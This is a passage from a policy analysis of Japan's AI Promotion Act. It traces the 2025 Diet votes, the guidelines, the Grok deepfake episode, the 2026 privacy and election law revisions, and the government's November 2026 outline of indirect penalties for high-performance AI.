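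In the full lower house, the CDP's table again lists only the JCP and Reiwa as opponents. For the upper house, The Japan News' *Japan’s House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025) lists the LDP, Komeito, the CDP, Ishin and the Democratic Party for the People in favour. The CDP's table lists the JCP and Reiwa against, along with what appear to be the small NHK Party and some members outside the party groups.

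The CDP considered the bill inadequate on risk but voted for it. The party explained that it accepted the government's two reasons for legislating and had secured a resolution covering its main concerns.

There was a good argument for voting for the bill, because the CDP objected mostly to what it left out, and defeating it would not have added the missing protections. Without the bill, officials could not have used Article 16 to survey deepfake apps, and the woman in the fake picture would have had the same remedies as before. Shiokawa, by contrast, objected to a principle in the bill itself, which a resolution could not remove.

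But the CDP could have pressed for changes to the text. In the same session it proposed 24 amendments to government bills, and ten passed, including one to a bill on electronic evidence in criminal cases. The CDP agreed to support that bill after negotiations added two protections that are now law: a one-year limit on orders forbidding companies to reveal a demand for data, and a clause requiring investigators to take particular care not to collect personal information unrelated to the case. A comparable clause on deepfakes or automated decisions would have been worth more than items 4 and 8.

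The CDP's bargaining position on the AI bill was probably weaker than this record suggests. The LDP and Komeito won 215 of the 465 lower-house seats in 2024 and Ishin won 38, so the government needed only Ishin's support to pass the bill. The CDP could not defeat it unless Ishin also voted against it.

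## What has happened to the no-penalty approach and to rights protection since 2025?

Eighteen months after the Diet passed the Act without penalties, the government decided to add some. A government panel outlined the amendment on 27 November 2026. It targets AI powerful enough to help someone mount a cyberattack or build a weapon, and would do little about the deepfakes and privacy problems that Diet members had raised in 2025. The Diet took up parts of those problems in the privacy and election laws in the summer of 2026.

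### The guidelines and the first plan

On 19 December 2025, the AI Strategic Headquarters adopted the guidelines that Article 13 calls for. According to One Asia Lawyers Group, they list ten considerations, including fairness, safety and privacy, and five things that companies in particular should do. Under the guidelines, managers should oversee AI throughout a product's life. Companies should explain, within reason, where their training data came from, look for ways criminals could misuse a product, plan for breakdowns, and keep talking to the people whose data they use. They should also try to develop watermarks or similar techniques to help people recognise AI-made content.

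The guidelines set no absolute standard, and each organisation judges what its role and product require. A conscientious company can use them as a sensible checklist. Under the same guidelines, the developer of an app that turns photographs of people into fake nudes should assess and reduce the risk of crime, but does not break the law by ignoring this advice.

The guidelines address businesses, including foreign companies. The responsible minister had already told the lower house on 8 April 2025 that the Act applied to companies abroad that did business with people in Japan, for example by offering a service in Japanese.

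The cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December. The first chapter of the Japanese draft that the Cabinet Office put before the Headquarters aims to make Japan the country where it is easiest to develop and use AI, which was Kiuchi's phrase rather than the LDP's. Governance was one of the plan's four basic policies, alongside faster use of AI, stronger development and adapting society to working with AI. The Headquarters had met five times by 10 July 2026, and its 2026 agendas were mostly about revising the plan and about AI strategies for particular industries.

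The economy ministry also addressed rights in April 2026, when it issued a guide to civil liability for harm caused by AI. The guide distinguishes AI that assists a person's judgment from AI that a person relies on in place of their own judgment. It partly answers Nakayama's complaint that nobody knew who was liable, but it only interprets existing law, and a court could disagree with it.

### What happened when officials asked

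The best-known case came in January 2026. Users of X had been asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised pictures, and Grok had posted the results publicly. The Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards. On 16 January Onoda Kimi, then the minister for AI strategy, said that if X did not comply, the government would consider every option, including legal measures.

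X had announced restrictions on such edits two days earlier. Regulators in several other countries, some with powers to fine or block the service, were also pressing it, so Japan's request probably had little influence. If X had refused, Onoda could not have used the Act to order it to comply.

Similar cases arose over copyright. Foreign video generators had been producing clips that closely resembled famous Japanese characters, and on 26 February a TikTok Japan executive reported to the LDP's AI panel on one such tool, Seedance 2.0. The party's May 2026 white paper, *AIホワイトペーパー2.0*, attributes some improvements by foreign companies to requests from the government and the LDP. The LDP is judging its own efforts, but the claim is plausible for companies with a brand to protect in Japan.

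In November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group acknowledged that some other businesses had failed to help with investigations under Article 16. It didn't name the companies or the investigations, so it is hard to know how much this mattered. Still, the Yomiuri had asked in its March 2025 editorial whether companies would follow guidance that nobody could enforce, and the working group had now officially confirmed that some would not.

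### The LDP returns to penalties

In April 2026 the governing party's AI and Web3 panel urged the government to study penalties for businesses that ignore requests for reports or information, according to Asia Today's *Japan ruling party seeks AI penalties over deepfakes, piracy* (2026). The panel was responding to deepfakes and to unauthorised copies of anime and manga characters. It wanted companies to explain how they prevented such output, how they handled training data and what they had corrected.

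In its white paper of 19 May, the LDP asked the Cabinet Office to consider more effective measures, including penalties, against "malicious" businesses that do not comply with requests under Article 16. It warned that Japan must not know less than other governments in an emergency, since the United States, Europe and China all had wider powers to demand information. The February 2024 proposal had made almost the same argument. The party now described that proposal as the foundation of the Act, although the Act had left out the proposal's duties and fines.

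The LDP also changed its view of when to legislate. For AI, the white paper rejects the usual practice of waiting for evidence of harm before writing a law, because the technology moves too fast for lawmakers to start drafting after a serious accident. The lower house committee's item 14 had asked for regulation only after a new risk had emerged. The white paper's reasoning is a strong argument for having powers ready in advance, but a weaker one for detailed rules, which might not fit the accident that occurs.

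On copyright, the party wanted officials to use their existing powers more actively. It said they should demand explanations from services that often generate infringing material, including what the training data contained, and then give guidance under the Act. It noted that few Japanese companies had sued. It also asked ministries to make clear that imitating a performer's voice without permission can infringe publicity rights, and to keep discussing whether performers need a new law.

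The white paper also covered a newer concern, AI-enabled cyberattacks. In November 2025 the American developer Anthropic had reported a spying campaign in which AI carried out most of the attack, and in April 2026 it withheld its Mythos model from general release because the model could find large numbers of unknown software flaws. This was one concern among several in May, but by November it had largely replaced deepfakes and copyright as the reason for penalties.

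The cabinet moved towards the party's position in *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), adopted on 14 July. It promised to use Article 16 more quickly and to keep actively reviewing the rules, including the Act itself. In August, One Asia Lawyers Group told its clients to regard the Act as a first step towards stricter regulation, which proved correct within three months.

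### Privacy, elections and copyright in the summer of 2026

The Diet passed the delayed revision of the APPI in July 2026. Organisations may now share personal data without consent if the recipient uses it only to compile statistics, or to develop AI in a way that counts as compiling statistics. The revision attaches duties to this exception and introduces administrative fines for breaking them, according to comments by the business federation JANE (2026) that quote the government's description of the bill. The final law keeps both the looser consent rules and the fines proposed in 2025.

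How much the revision weakens privacy depends on which kinds of AI training the regulator accepts as statistics, especially whether it accepts training chatbots that might repeat a line from a patient's file. JANE complained in June that the conditions for the exception and the cases that could lead to a fine were both unclear, and feared that companies would avoid legitimate uses. Patients have at least as much reason to want clear conditions, because they can't refuse a transfer that the exception allows.

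The privacy commission's policy for the revision, published in January 2026, also proposed requiring consent from a parent or guardian for children under 16 and making it easier for people to stop a company using data about their faces. It did not propose a right to have a person reconsider an automated decision, so a job applicant whom an AI system marks down for her accent is in much the same position as in 2025.

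The election law, also amended in July, requires labels on realistic AI-generated images and video in online election material. The requirement takes effect in March 2027, before the nationwide local elections due that April. Labels will help voters when a campaign uses AI openly, for example to show a bridge the candidate wants to build, but someone who fakes a candidate's confession to bribery will leave the label off. The missing label may still be useful, since it is easier to establish that a label is missing than that the confession is false, but someone has to notice the video before polling day.

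In August 2026 the government endorsed another voluntary measure on copyright, a set of non-binding principles on generative AI, intellectual property and transparency. The draft, which was open for consultation from December 2025 to January 2026, used a "comply or explain" system, in which a company either follows a principle or explains why it doesn't. A company that does neither breaks no law. An illustrator may learn more about how a developer trained its model, but she still can't stop training that the 2019 copyright exception allows.

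### The amendment takes shape

The working group on the Act, led by Shishido of the University of Tokyo, first met on 28 October 2026. Three of its seven members, Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai, had drafted the tougher proposal of February 2024 and worked on the LDP's white paper. On 9 November, Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae told an international conference on AI security that Japan was reviewing the Act and related rules, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

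Members thought Article 16 worked in some respects and failed in others. It refers to cases in which AI has already infringed people's rights, so it is doubtful whether officials can use it to demand a report when they only fear an infringement. Members also pointed out that the laws for particular industries mostly govern the use of AI, not the development and testing of models.

Officials proposed duties to take safety measures and to report, along with powers to recommend and to order. The working group kept these in its outline of 18 November and added a larger role for the AI Safety Institute, the government body that evaluates models. On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined the bill, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026).

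Suppose a criminal uses a foreign chatbot to write software that shuts down the computers of several Japanese hospitals. Under the November plans, the chatbot's provider should already have had safeguards against such use. It must report the serious harm, and officials can demand more information. If they find the safeguards inadequate, they can recommend improvements, then order them if the provider does not make them. A penalty for the poor safeguards becomes possible only after that order. Refusing to report carries a separate penalty.

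The working group called these "indirect" penalties. It thought it wrong to punish companies directly for what they did or failed to do in developing and using AI, and wanted to punish only defiance of the authorities. This protects a company that made an honest mistake about a risk nobody understood. But it also lets a reckless company wait for an order before it spends anything on safety, and the company may escape punishment for harm it caused earlier.

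The amounts are less certain than the structure, and the outline of 18 November gave none. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the technology site Paktechstan, puts the maximum fine for disobeying an order at 100 million yen, about $628,000, and the maximum prison term for individuals at one year. It also reports on-site inspections, penalties for false reports and a power to name companies that do not comply. Jiji Press's shorter report of the same panel meeting confirms penalties and stronger powers but does not give these details, so the figures are best treated as provisional.

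If they are right, the fine of 100 million yen is small compared with those elsewhere. According to the working group's comparison, the European Union can fine developers of the largest models up to 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, and California can fine them up to $1 million. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could easily pay 100 million yen, and a public order from the Japanese government would probably worry it more. The naming power would also settle the old doubt about whether officials may publish the name of a company that ignores them.

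### Which companies it would cover

The working group proposed two tests for who must comply. The first, based on performance, would cover a provider if its AI could play a central part in causing serious harm. Specialised products with little potential for harm may be exempt. The second, based on use in Japan, would cover a foreign service once people there use it "to a certain extent", a condition meant to let companies know that they have duties in Japan.

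Neither test had a numerical threshold in November. European and Californian lawmakers start from the amount of computing used to train a model, with thresholds of 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California. Members of the working group warned that capable models would need less computing over time, and some wanted to measure abilities as well. The 2025 study group had doubted model size as a test for the same reason. Measuring ability is the better test, but a company can calculate its computing in advance, whereas it may not know whether its model crosses an ability threshold until after an evaluation.

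A company that merely builds another firm's model into its product would probably have lighter duties, because the original provider is better placed to make the model safe. A hospital software firm using Claude, for example, could rely on Anthropic's safeguards. Lighter duties seem right for most products, though a firm can weaken those safeguards by connecting the model to tools the original provider never tested.

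The companies that spoke to the working group on 11 November disagreed more about the form of rules than about whether to have them. Anthropic's Japanese branch called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported binding duties for developers of the most advanced models, including a duty to report serious incidents. It asked Japan to accept reports that companies already make under the Hiroshima AI Process, as both Diet committees had requested in 2025. Google warned against duties that companies must meet before releasing a model, and wanted incident reports limited to cases such as serious harm that had actually happened in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, feared that only domestic companies would bear the burden if the rules did not cover services run from abroad.

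That fear is reasonable, because an order is hard to enforce against a provider with no office or assets in Japan. Models whose weights anyone can download are even harder to control, because the developer may be unknown and there may be no service for officials to regulate. Members raised this problem at the first meeting, but the November outline does not solve it because it is built around service providers.

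### Deepfakes and privacy

The amendment would leave most of the rights disputes of 2025 to other laws. Officials had seen a strong need for new law only where high-performance AI posed one of a few specified risks. The working group then limited those risks to serious social disruption from cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and AI that behaves in unexpected ways. Kyodo, a Japanese news agency, likewise presented the penalties as a response to threats such as loss of control.

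Sexual deepfakes, false accusations and misuse of personal data fall outside this list. A woman whose colleague makes a fake nude picture of her would gain nothing, since the app he used may not be a high-performance system and the harm to her, however serious, does not disrupt society. A doctor whom a chatbot falsely accuses of abusing patients would not benefit either, even if the chatbot used one of the world's most capable models. In both cases, officials would still depend on Article 16 and the company's willingness to answer.

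In April the LDP had wanted penalties because companies were ignoring questions about deepfakes and copied characters. The working group cited companies' refusal to cooperate as a reason for legislating. Yet a company that refused to answer questions about sexual deepfakes in 2026 could refuse again after the amendment.

There is a decent argument for keeping the safety duties narrow, but it applies much less to a power to ask questions. A duty to prevent every kind of harm would be far too vague, and members warned that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the law covered them. Members also wanted privacy and industry laws to handle whatever they could. But officials could be given a penalty for refusing to answer in any serious Article 16 case without having to tell companies in advance how to build their products. At the first meeting, one member came close to proposing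 this by suggesting that it might be time to make some disclosure compulsory. The upper house committee's item 14 had dealt with such cases.

The Diet could still widen the amendment. As of 27 November, the government had not finalised the bill. Faisal reported that the government planned to submit it to the 2027 ordinary session, which normally opens in January.
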